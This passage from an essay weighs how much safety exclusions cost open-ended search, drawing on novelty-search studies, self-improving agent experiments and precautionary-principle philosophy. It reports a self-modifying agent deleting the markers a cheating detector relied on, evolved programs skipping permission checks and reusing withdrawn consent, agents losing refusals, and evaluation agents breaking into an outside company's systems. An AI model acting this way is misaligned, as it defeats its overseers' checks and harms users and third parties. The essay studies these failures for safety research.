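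Heavy pruning can even speed up a search. Novelty search tends to get lost in very large spaces, so Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, added a person who picked promising robots and could then request novel descendants of them. This solved the deceptive mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone, even though the person passed over most of the candidates on the screen. How much a search discards seems to matter less than whether the judge can recognise a good ancestor, and a safety reviewer is not looking for good ancestors.

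The Darwin Gödel Machine also prunes, discarding any agent that does not compile or can no longer edit code. This probably blocks few discoveries, because each agent produces its offspring by editing its own code, and one that cannot edit would have no offspring anyway. Pruning could block more discoveries in another version that Zhang and colleagues ran, where the original agent did all the editing and could in principle have repaired a broken agent.

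The system also ran under safety restrictions. Its agents worked in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and they could not modify the host computer. There was no comparison run without these restrictions, so it is unknown how much they limited the score, if at all, but it still rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

### Barring candidates from breeding

Minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010, is a closer parallel to a safety rule. It tests every candidate against a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition for reproduction. Candidates that fail get a novelty score of zero, which almost rules them out as parents, and the rest compete on novelty as usual. The rule therefore restricts which candidates the search builds on, but not which ones it generates or tests.

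Gomes and colleagues report that this search solved two maze tasks more consistently than either plain novelty search or goal-directed search. The mazes had no outer walls, so plain novelty search used much of its effort on robots that wandered into the open, where there was always somewhere new to go. Excluding those robots left more effort for exploring the maze itself, so pruning helped discovery in these tasks.

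The method also has weaknesses. A badly chosen criterion can rule out whole types of solution. If no candidate in the starting population passes, every candidate scores zero and the search proceeds at random until one passes. If the criterion is very strict, most offspring of passing parents fail, and the search wastes its tests on them. Gomes and colleagues had earlier proposed starting with a loose criterion and gradually tightening it, and this approach outperformed several other methods. It works for a usefulness criterion, but a safety rule that started loose would let through the most dangerous candidates at the beginning.

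### Breeding the failures separately

Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, proposed keeping the candidates that fail and breeding them in a separate population. Candidates mate only within their own population, but the search assigns each offspring to a population based on whether it passes. Failing parents can therefore have a passing child, which brings new material into the passing population.

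Liapis and colleagues always selected for novelty in the passing population. In the failing population, they tried selecting for closeness to passing and, separately, for novelty.

They tested these methods on maps for a strategy game. Each map is a grid of open ground, obstacles, player bases and resources, and it is playable if open paths connect every base to all the other bases and resources. Barring unplayable maps from breeding worked badly when playable maps were rare. With large maps and offspring that combined parts of two parents, the search that barred unplayable maps found a playable one in only 3 of 20 runs, while the search that bred unplayable maps towards playability found one in all 20. Raising the population from 100 to 500 maps helped the first search, but it still succeeded in only 13 runs.

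*Constrained Novelty Search*, a larger study by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, used 50 runs for each condition, with 100 maps bred for 100 generations. It covered three map sizes. Out of a million random maps, 30,000 were playable at the small size, 852 at the medium size and 10 at the large size. New maps came either from crossover, which combines two parents and adds an occasional mutation, or from mutation alone, which changes 5% to 20% of one parent's tiles.

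The table compares the barring search with the better of the two separate-breeding searches in each case. Diversity is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps at the end of a run.

| Map size and variation | Diversity with failures barred | Diversity with failures bred separately | Loss from barring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, crossover | 0.402 | 0.523 | 23% |
| Medium, crossover | 0.299 | 0.481 | 38% |
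| Large, crossover | 0.176 | 0.361 | 51% |
| Small, mutation | 0.577 | 0.607 | 5% |
| Medium, mutation | 0.567 | 0.577 | 2% |
| Large, mutation | 0.540 | 0.544 | 1% |

The same rule on the same maps reduces diversity by up to half with crossover but hardly at all with mutation. A likely reason is that crossover mostly rearranges what the parents already contain, so a search that bars a map also loses material it cannot easily make again, while mutation keeps supplying new material. The crossover figure for large maps is uncertain because only 7 of the 50 runs that barred maps found any playable map.

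Part of that loss comes from the difficulty of finding a first playable map. Liapis and colleagues removed this difficulty by adding one hand-made map to the starting population. With large maps and crossover, barring then gave a diversity of 0.274, against 0.431 for the better separate-breeding search, so a 36% loss remained. With mutation, barring did slightly better, at 0.490 against 0.472.

An AI search will often start with a candidate that already works. The Darwin Gödel Machine did, and it also changes one parent at a time. The seeded runs with mutation are therefore the closest match, and they suggest that barring candidates does little to hinder discovery. But a coding agent is very different from a grid of tiles, so the match is loose.

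Which of the two separate-breeding searches works better also depends on map size and the starting population. With crossover, breeding the failures for novelty gave the most diverse medium maps, but breeding them towards playability worked better on large maps, because that search found its first playable map after about 9 generations instead of 60. When the starting population already contained a playable map, breeding the failures for novelty was better on large maps too.

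Each of the searches that bred failures separately did significantly better than barring them in 28 of 42 comparisons. Most of the exceptions came from small populations, where dividing the candidates between two groups leaves few in each. Keeping the failures was not enough by itself. Liapis and colleagues also reserved at least half of all offspring for playable parents. Without that measure, the search that bred failures for novelty ended its large-map crossover runs with about one playable map on average, compared with 44 with it.

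The diversity measure counts a map and its mirror image as different, though they play identically. Liapis and colleagues also warn that it may favour mutation, which scatters changes across the tiles. This could partly explain the near-equality in the lower half of the table.

Barring unplayable maps hardly seems to hinder discovery when compared with plain novelty search, which has no rule about playability and ended its large-map crossover runs with an average of 0.1 playable maps out of 100. However, an unplayable map is worthless by definition, while an unsafe agent or program may be very valuable, so we can't assume safety rules have the same advantage.

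### When testing a barred candidate does harm

Separate breeding requires a search to generate, test, keep and breed the candidates that a safety rule would bar. Liapis and colleagues could do this freely because an unplayable map harms nobody. With crossover, about half of the final population was unplayable, so a run of 100 generations tests roughly 5,000 unplayable maps. If these were dangerous candidates and each test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident per run would be about 39%.

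Liapis and colleagues also suggest using the method for walking robots. Existing searches stop a simulation when the robot falls and give its controller a novelty score of zero. A separate population could instead breed the fallen robots to stay up longer. This is sensible in a simulator, where a fall is harmless, but real robots would keep falling in each generation.

A search can sometimes test candidates harmlessly by inspecting them instead of simulating them. For example, a program decides whether a game map is playable by tracing the paths between bases and resources, without anyone playing the game. A search could likewise inspect an agent's code to see whether it still contains its permission check. It could breed the failing agents by inspection alone and run a descendant only after it passed. This works for hazards that are visible in the code. But if the only way to recognise a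 hazard is to run the candidate, and a single run could be catastrophic, the search has to reject doubtful candidates before testing them. It then has no test results to guide a separate population.

Breeding failed candidates separately towards passing a safety filter could also send more unsafe candidates past it than an ordinary search would, even if no test ever caused an accident. Liapis and colleagues favour separate breeding partly because the best permitted designs often lie at the edge of what is permitted, such as a cheap machine part that only just meets its safety threshold. Their path check is exact, so a map that barely passes is still playable. But a safety filter makes mistakes, and breeding candidates to pass it may favour unsafe ones that it wrongly accepts.

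## What is the evidence that safety exclusions are cheap and effective?

An exclusion is only worth having if there is a real hazard to prevent, and self-improving agents have already produced several. The evidence that exclusions can prevent such hazards with little downside comes mostly from one set of experiments in 2026, on programs that evolve to do authorised work more efficiently. Restricting which programs could run removed nearly all the unsafe behaviour, while restricting only which programs could become parents removed none of it.

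### Hazards that have already appeared

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, once reached a perfect score by disabling a detector for faked tool use. When its context grew very long, the language model inside it sometimes wrote out a test command and a list of passed tests as ordinary text, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to evolve agents that don't do this. Their software added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

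Agent 114 got the full 2.0 points after only two modifications. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an explicit instruction not to, so the detector found nothing even though the underlying problem remained. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

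A rule against removing the markers would not have deprived this search of anything useful, because agent 114's score was worthless. A broader rule against editing the logging code might have prevented the search from producing agent 96, whose ancestors had begun by improving the logging.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) measured how agents' safety changes as they improve themselves. One coding agent worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote down the strategies it had learned. A search program called AFlow rearranged another agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its score on coding tasks. The researchers asked both agents for harmful code before and after these changes, then tried adding a short safety instruction. They told the first agent, for example, to treat its memories as references only.

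| Agent and measure | Before | After evolving | With a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: successful harmful requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful harmful requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither process had a harmful objective. AFlow's final workflow made three attempts at each task and chose among them. This selection could favor the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one when the request was harmful. The safety instructions added very little overhead, but they restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

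An instruction helped more when agents were choosing outside software. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public coding projects and offered the projects to agents. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of them by default, but 69.0% when told to assess safety first.

Safety can also collapse suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent that learned from its past cases behaved steadily for 50 rounds, and a safety check at that point would have shown no problem. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating for it, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

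The danger extends beyond laboratory tasks. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Programs that save money by skipping checks

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, tested what happens to such failures over many generations. The team built four kinds of task: reading data within a session, writing files inside a permitted folder, using tools that need approval, and acting on a user's consent. In each task, a program receives a stream of requests mixed with events that change its permissions, such as a user withdrawing consent.

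In the consent task, asking the user for permission uses 12 units and carrying out the action uses 1. A program can therefore save a lot by remembering an earlier answer, which is safe until the answer changes.

Each experiment begins with a correct program, the founder. In every generation, an editor (a language model that stays the same throughout) writes two revisions of a parent program. The current program and the two revisions then go through a set of tests. When the aim is efficiency, the most efficient program that passes goes into use.

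The environment keeps its own record of every action, so a program can't hide an unauthorised one. A program counts as fully correct only if it also completes all the permitted work, so it can't succeed by refusing every request. To find out what each rule contributes, Zhang and colleagues ran branches that started from the same point and differed in only one rule.

### Checking what runs and checking what breeds

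In one experiment, the permission rules changed after four generations. For example, a permission could now depend on another permission further up a chain. Someone could then revoke it without changing the local version number, which many programs used to decide whether a stored answer was still valid. The experiment had 72 histories, 12 for each combination of three editors and two kinds of new rule.

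Although every program had evolved under the full set of initial tests, 22 of the 24 programs written by one editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were unsafe after the change. The founders remained correct because they checked permission on every request.

Zhang and colleagues then varied whether parents had to pass the new tests and whether the program in use had to pass them. Where either requirement was absent, the system relied on old scores for that decision. They also applied independent tests, which combined events in ways the original tests had not. The table gives the number of unsafe programs at the end of the 72 histories and the number of unsafe choices among the 432 made along the way.

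| New tests required for | Unsafe at end, original tests | Unsafe at end, independent tests | Unsafe parents chosen | Unsafe programs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 | 47 | 132 |
| Parents only | 22 | 23 | 0 | 132 |
| Program in use only | 0 | 2 | 46 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Barring unsafe parents had no effect by itself, because the system kept running the old unsafe programs. It was enough on the original tests to bar unsafe programs from use, even though the search kept breeding from unsafe parents. Also barring unsafe parents reduced failures on the independent tests from two to none, but this difference is too small to be reliable. Zero failures in 72 histories is still compatible with a failure rate of a few percent.

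An exclusion applied at deployment restricts the search less than one applied at any of the other four possible points, and here it provided nearly all the protection. Checking only the program in use required 23% more test runs than relying on old scores, and the resulting programs still cost 36% less to run than the founder program. Waiting until deployment to exclude unsafe programs works only because testing them in a simulation does no harm.

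The same problem appeared with existing search software. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 histories using either OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, or the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of the 48 histories, unsafe programs stayed in first place after the permission rules changed because they kept their old scores, and they were still there after 100 edits. All 22 archives contained a correct alternative.

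In one case, program 3 in the archive still had a score of 0.108 from before the change, though it would have scored zero on the new tests. The system kept choosing it even though programs 9 and 13 were correct. As soon as the researchers refreshed the scores, the system switched to program 13, before the editor had written anything new.

In matched runs of 60 edits, refreshing the scores reduced the number of unsafe programs from 22 to 0 and raised the number of fully correct ones from 7 to 48. On the independent tests, the number of unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3. Removing the unsafe programs from first place therefore improved the results, because the search had already found a better program but ranked it lower.

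### What runs when nothing passes

A safety test can reject every available program, including the one in use. If A is the set of programs that pass in a given generation, a simple system follows this rule:

- If A contains any programs, run the best of them.
- If A is empty, keep running the current program.

The second line leaves a program running that has just failed its safety test. In a comparison that began with 42 failed programs, every proposal from GPT-5.6 Sol was rejected in 6 cases, and every proposal from another editor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was rejected in 8. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the founder gave a safe program.

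Going back to a stored program isn't always possible. In another experiment, a new requirement made every stored program invalid, including the founder, so the only safe option was to stop until a repair passed. Of the 24 histories, 23 recovered after one generation and the other after two.

An exclusion therefore needs its own default for when no candidate has been shown to be safe. In these tasks, pausing caused little delay because repairs came quickly. If a repair took months, the same default would cause a much longer delay.

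### Unsafe ancestors and repair

Using unsafe programs as parents could slow repair, although barring them was not necessary for safe deployment. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs that had become unsafe under three weaker editors. In one branch, the editor revised the failed program, and in the other it revised the founder. The editors received the same kind of information about failures in both branches. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe in the first branch and 1 in the second.

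Most of that difference came from one editor, Qwen3 Coder. When stronger editors worked on the same 42 programs, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all of them whether it started from the failed program or the founder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one unsafe when it started from the failed program and none when it started from the founder. Starting from the founder may therefore help less as editors improve.

Histories that began with correct programs showed a similar pattern. In the consent tasks, 61 of 72 histories became unsafe at some point when each edit built on the current program, and 63 did when each edit returned to the founder. Returning to the founder did not prevent failures but made them much easier to get rid of, since only 7 of those histories were unsafe at the end, compared with 48 of the others.

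The exclusion is also very broad, because it bars every later program from being a parent, including the harmless ones. Across all four tasks, programs evolved under this exclusion cost 47.9% less to run than the founder, while those that built on the current program cost 60.9% less. Not all of this gap is lost discovery, because some of the additional savings came from skipping necessary checks.

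### What full checking costs

The main study followed 288 histories for 12 generations. The methods in the first two rows of this table used partial tests for three generations and full tests after that. The execution guard in the third row is separate software that blocks unauthorised actions while the program runs. The method in the fourth row could return to any stored program that passed the current tests.

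| Rule | Unsafe at end | Fully correct at end | Reduction in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Return to the founder for each edit | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Execution guard | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Return to a stored program that passes | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The guard prevented all unauthorised actions, but 35 programs still failed to do some of their permitted work. Full testing left no programs unsafe or incomplete.

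Full testing reduces savings by 17.5 percentage points, but a good part of that difference probably came from programs skipping work they should have done. Only 193 of the 288 programs in the first row were fully correct. In the consent tasks, savings had reached 70.6% by the third generation, when only 15.3% of the programs were safe. Cost fell in 60 of the 61 cases where a program in those tasks became unsafe.

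Larger safe savings also seem to have been available. In a smaller set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the cost of the consent tasks by 75.8% without putting an unsafe program into use. Weaker editors may lose more from a safety rule because they find fewer savings that comply with it.

These percentages leave out the cost of testing. Suppose each new program handles B batches of work before the next one replaces it. The total cost, as a fraction of what the founder would have cost, is then

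R(B) = a + v/B

where a is the average running cost and v is the testing cost per generation, measured in batches of the founder's work. For full testing from the start, Zhang and colleagues report a total of 0.628 at 100 batches and 0.604 at 10,000. This gives a of about 0.604 and v of about 2.4, so testing pays for itself after roughly six batches. A program that serves for less time than that costs more to test than it saves.

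Most candidates in an open-ended search never serve users, and testing all of them this thoroughly could be expensive. A deployment rule requires full tests only for the few candidates that somebody wants to use.

It is unclear how far these results extend. The programs became more efficient at fixed tasks and did not have to discover anything of a new kind. Each history also began with a correct program and ran for at most 100 edits, so the experiments provide little evidence about discoveries that come at the end of a long and dangerous lineage. Zhang and colleagues supplied the safety rules themselves and assumed that the tests applied them correctly.

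The hazard may also be less common elsewhere. When the researchers evolved agents for airline and retail customer service, they found no clear increase in unauthorised actions over six generations.

### A cohort with its own validator

*Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that exploration and safety need not compete if different agents are responsible for them. A Disrupter agent proposes unusual actions, a Broker looks up ideas from distant fields, and a Validator blocks unsafe actions before they run. The system turns failures into lasting rules, called Scars, which later cohorts inherit.

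Liu tested the system in a simulated space with two remote targets and danger zones across the paths to them. In 20 runs of 150 steps, the full cohort found the more remote target 95% of the time and took no unsafe actions. Without the Validator, the safety filter, it found that target in 25% of runs and took an average of 28.6 unsafe actions. Taken at face value, these results show that the filter nearly quadrupled the rate at which the system found the more remote target.

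This evidence deserves little weight. The Validator applies the same rules that define an unsafe action in the simulation, so a result of zero unsafe actions is almost guaranteed. Liu doesn't explain why removing the Validator should make the targets harder to find. There is also a calculation error in the summary, which states that Scars reduce the use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 15.1%. The reported averages, 72,180 with Scars and 83,060 without, give 13.1%.

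Liu also reports no breaches in 1,000 runs on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, but lists testing on AgentHarm as future work in the same paper.

The failures that Liu describes are more useful. The Validator blocked harmless commands that contained words such as "delete", even for temporary files. One Scar that was meant to stop agents from deleting databases also stopped them from reading them. The system chooses each Scar S by maximising

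R(S) = −w₁·FPR(S) − w₂·FNR(S) − w₃·Len(S)

where FPR is the share of past successful actions that the rule would block, FNR is the share of past failures that it would miss, Len is its length, and the w's are weights. The last term favours short rules, which tend to be broad. The first counts mistakes only among actions that agents have already tried, so a rule can look faultless and still bar a stepping stone that nobody has reached yet.

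Scars also accumulate until someone revokes them, so over-exclusion can grow from one generation to the next. The simulation was poorly suited to detecting this because the full cohort produced an average of only two Scars per run. Cohorts without Scars found both targets in every run, while those with Scars found them in 95% and 100% of runs, a difference of a single run.

### Filtering training data

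Much larger experiments have excluded dangerous material from language models' training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list. It either removed these documents immediately or passed them to a small classifier, which checked whether they were about the dangerous topic. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

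All the models trained on the same amount of text, so this is close to the equal-budget comparison needed to measure the losses from an exclusion. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous topic, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

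This happened even though the filter was imprecise. In the last stage of training, the list of terms alone removed 9.36% of the documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. By the classifier's standard, almost half of the documents that the list removed were harmless. Removing them did no visible damage to unrelated abilities, but a loss would be more likely to appear in closely related subjects, such as vaccine research.

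*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about toxic language. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were also better at recognising it, and later training could remove this tendency more easily. The advantage could shrink if the training data contained too much toxic text.

The two results are compatible because they concern different hazards. Producing a biological weapon requires specialised knowledge, which a model can lack. Being rude requires almost no such knowledge, so a model may benefit from having seen what it should avoid.

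A similar distinction probably applies to search. If a hazard depends on a rare and specialised component, there is good reason to exclude that component early. If any agent might develop the hazard by chance, such as skipping a permission check, it may be better to keep some unsafe examples in the archive for building better tests, while barring them from deployment.

Filtering training documents does little harm, but that result doesn't carry over so easily to search, where candidates descend from one another. Removing 8% of a model's training documents leaves the rest intact. If a search lost 8% of its candidates at random, nearly every fifty-step route would be closed because it would be missing at least one step.

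### Does a search rediscover what was barred?

An exclusion can fail if the search finds what was excluded again. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of their defences withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. An agent with access to the web or a public registry of skills might similarly recover an excluded skill.

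A search can also produce a hazard again without outside help. In one of the long histories that Zhang and colleagues followed, the chosen program was correct after 20 edits, unsafe after 63, correct after 68 and unsafe again after 93. The code was different each time, so the system had not returned to an old program. When they chose programs by the current tests in all 48 of these histories, the independent tests still found at least one unsafe choice in 8. In 6 of those, an unsafe choice came after the system had already chosen a correct program.

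Repeated chances make a good filter less effective than it looks. Suppose each new candidate has a probability r of reinventing the hazard, and the filter misses a fraction m of such cases. The chance that at least one gets through in N candidates is

1 − (1 − rm)^N

If r is 1% and m is 5%, the chance is about 4% for a search of 80 candidates, the length of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main runs, and over 99% for a search of 10,000. Remembering past failures might lower r, but Liu's evidence is inconsistent. Unsafe proposals fell from 10.2 to 0.05 over five generations that inherited Scars, but in the main simulation, cohorts made about 40 unsafe proposals per run with or without Scars.

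Rediscovery also makes it harder to claim that an exclusion is effective and loses little of value. If a search can easily find another route to whatever a rule removed, little is lost, but the hazard may return the same way. If it can't, the rule is effective, but anything useful that was removed with the hazard is lost too. An exclusion can be effective and lose little of value only if the useful part can return without the dangerous part and the filter can distinguish between them.

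Results on the consent tasks were mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol found safe, low-cost ways to reuse a user's consent. In another case, a failed program reused consent that the user had withdrawn. The repair added one condition, which compared the saved consent with the current state. On a test with four requests, the repaired program made no unauthorised actions, down from two before the repair. But it now asked the user every time, and its cost rose from 16 units to 50.

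## Should the searcher have to prove safety first?

None of the experiments on exclusions followed a long search through truly dangerous candidates, so neither side can yet prove its claim where the stakes are highest. Under a precautionary rule, people would act against a possible harm in the meantime, without waiting for proof. In its strong form, the rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the search.

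### A weak and a strong version

The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a United Nations agreement, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

SEHN's *Wingspread Statement* gives a strong version of this requirement. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and says the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. The statement came out of a 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, with around 35 participants by the count in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Behind it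 is the complaint, described in a precaution handbook among the documents of California's environmental agency (CalEPA, 2016), that the public has typically had to prove a substance is dangerous, while the people who make or use it are presumed innocent.

Suppose a regulator wants to stop a search from generating edits to its agents' permission checks. Under the Rio version, the regulator does not have to prove that such edits cause damage. But the damage at stake must be serious or irreversible, and the rule must be cost-effective, so somebody still has to offer evidence that it doesn't sacrifice too much discovery. Under the Wingspread version, any threat of harm is enough, and the laboratory has to make its case or accept the rule. (Both texts concern health and the environment, so applying them to a wiped disk already stretches them.)

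The Wingspread participants also asked for an open process that includes the people who might be affected and examines every alternative, including no action, so their version is less blunt than it first seems. An obvious alternative here is to let the search breed from such agents and bar them only from deployment. However, neither text specifies a standard of proof, so the burden could require anything from a plausible story to near-certainty.

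### The argument for putting the burden on the searcher

For open-ended search, the strong version rests on an argument like this:

1. An open-ended search may cause severe harm.
2. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the search.
3. The people who run the search control most of the evidence about its dangers.
4. People who expose outsiders to a possible severe harm, and who hold the evidence about it, should have to show that the danger is acceptably small.
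5. So the searcher must show that the search is safe before running it.

How severe the harm could be depends on what a search generates and what it has access to. A search that evolves pictures poses little risk. Sheth and colleagues would accept weaker safety guarantees in low-stakes areas such as art and games, but want tighter constraints in science, robotics and autonomous systems. Premise 1 therefore supports requiring proof of safety for particular searches, not for all open-ended search. It also needs a credible route from the search to the harm, because nobody can show that a program could never hurt anyone. Capable coding agents have such a route, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

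Hugging Face had no part in that evaluation, so premise 2 fits the case well. It fits the OpenClaw user less well, because that user had chosen the software that deleted the email. The premise is also weaker if the searcher can pay for the damage. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training runs must happen and that incidents should be kept to a minimum. Heelan thinks a run should go ahead only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. He thinks the situation could be very different if the damage has no upper limit.

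Exclusions can also harm outsiders. A patient who dies because an exclusion prevented the discovery of a drug did not agree to the exclusion. Premise 2 gives a reason to protect people who had no say, but either mistake can harm them.

Premise 3 is mostly true, though laboratories can share control of the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes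 it independently. Mowshowitz points out that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised.

The searcher's control of the evidence is a good reason to make the searcher produce it, but a weaker reason to decide against the searcher whenever it is inconclusive. The searcher also controls the evidence about how much an exclusion would impair the search. If searchers claim that an exclusion would cripple their search, outsiders therefore have the right, under premise 3, to ask for comparison runs.

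Most disagreement is likely to be about premise 4. Many countries apply something like it to new drugs and aircraft, but few apply it to software or most research. Someone also has to decide what counts as "acceptably small", for instance by comparing the expected losses from the two possible errors.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower kind of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It uses the maximin rule, which compares options by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule would stop people from crossing the road. Gardiner therefore restricts it to realistic outcomes and to special circumstances, which Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), sums up in four conditions:

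- Nothing is known about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution assures that catastrophe will be avoided.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Any alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

Suppose a search runs entirely in a sandbox, and the precaution would be not to run it. If the search breeds game maps or weak coding agents, it has no realistic route to catastrophe, so the last condition is not met. This is less clear with very capable agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain such models.

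Testers can also use a sandbox to learn something about the probabilities. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the testers could be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about 1%, at least for models of that ability. The cost condition fails for any search worth running, because not running it gives up all its discoveries.

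Worst-case reasoning makes a much better case for sandboxing a search than for forbidding it. Its conditions fit better when the search has access to live systems and the precaution is to cut that access. The probabilities are harder to estimate, because they depend on people and machines outside the experiment. A catastrophe is more plausible, and cutting access closes the most direct routes to it. The search loses only what it could not have learned in a sandbox. OpenAI now holds that frontier models should train without live internet access, though it grants that its safety requirements as a whole slow releases.

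The precautionary default can't settle how much exclusions would limit the search, because it depends on the assumption that they would limit it very little. Anyone who thinks an exclusion would cripple the search rejects that assumption. Supporters of the exclusion would first have to prove it, which the default was supposed to spare them from doing.

Even people who agree on being cautious can disagree about an exclusion that gives up much of a search's value. Steel notes that some scholars understand precaution as maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, and others as minimax regret, which picks the option that could fall least short of the best achievable result. Suppose an unrestricted search is worth 100 if its candidates prove harmless and −10 if they prove dangerous. If an exclusion reduces the value to 5 in both cases, maximin favors the exclusion, because 5 is better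 than −10. Minimax regret favors the unrestricted search, which can fall short by at most 15, while the exclusion can fall short by 95. If the exclusion instead keeps the value at 95 in both cases, both rules favor it.

Steel's objection is that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, on which many rules agree, so they give little guidance once a condition fails. Some philosophers also doubt that the probabilities need to be unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone who gives worse outcomes more weight could favor an exclusion even after thousands of escape tests. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule and points to a handful of precautionary practices in navigation, which cannot be ranked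 from weak to strong.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle fails as a guide to action. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that every option in the relevant cases, including inaction, creates some risk, so the principle forbids strict regulation, no regulation and everything in between. His example is drug approval, where strict testing protects patients from harmful drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. In an article for the Cato Institute, he adds that the strong version isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, which makes it easier to invoke both for and against regulation.

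This objection applies directly to exclusions. If an AI search might discover a treatment, barring some of its candidates might lead to deaths. The evidence for that is indirect, but so is much of the evidence about the hazard, and the strong version doesn't require full proof of cause and effect.

Steel calls this half of a dilemma. In its weak form, critics say, the principle is trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. In its strong form, it is incoherent. He finds several common replies inadequate:

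- Ignore any threat below a fixed level of evidence. The contradiction returns whenever the side effects of the precaution also reach that level.
- Consider only the danger under discussion. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics as a precaution would then ignore resistant bacteria, which is hard to justify.
- Treat doing harm as worse than failing to do good. But a government that imposes a regulation is also acting, so the harm its regulation does would count as harm done.

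The last reply may be stronger when a laboratory restricts its own search, because it is then refraining from something that could hurt others, and nobody has forced it to give up the discoveries. Steel's criticism applies in full when a regulator imposes the same rule.

Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he makes precise with a consistency requirement. Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what precaution to take, and it must not rule out the precaution it recommends. So anyone who proposes an exclusion has to apply the same thresholds to the exclusion's side effects.

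If the principle bars any class of candidates that could plausibly cause a single death, it would also bar a ban on a broad class of biological designs, because that ban could plausibly cause a death by blocking a treatment. If the threshold is instead an outbreak that kills millions, new pathogens still meet it, and the principle allows a ban on generating them unless the ban itself could just as credibly kill millions.

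The permission check is a harder case. A coding agent that skips the check may delete someone's files, but the agent in the earlier example also had a better way to recover from failed commands, which might have saved files. Deleting files and failing to save them are the same kind of harm, perhaps similar in size, so a ban on generating such agents could fail the consistency test. A ban on deploying them would probably pass, since their safer descendants could still inherit the recovery method.

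Consistency thus favors narrow exclusions. It also requires judging evidence of the hazard and evidence of lost discoveries by the same standard. If a plausible mechanism is enough to establish the hazard, it is also enough to establish the loss. The mazes and the Picbreeder skull provide such a mechanism by showing that a search can depend on ancestors that look worthless. Supporters of an exclusion who dismiss this evidence as too remote from real safety rules have to be equally strict about their evidence of the hazard.

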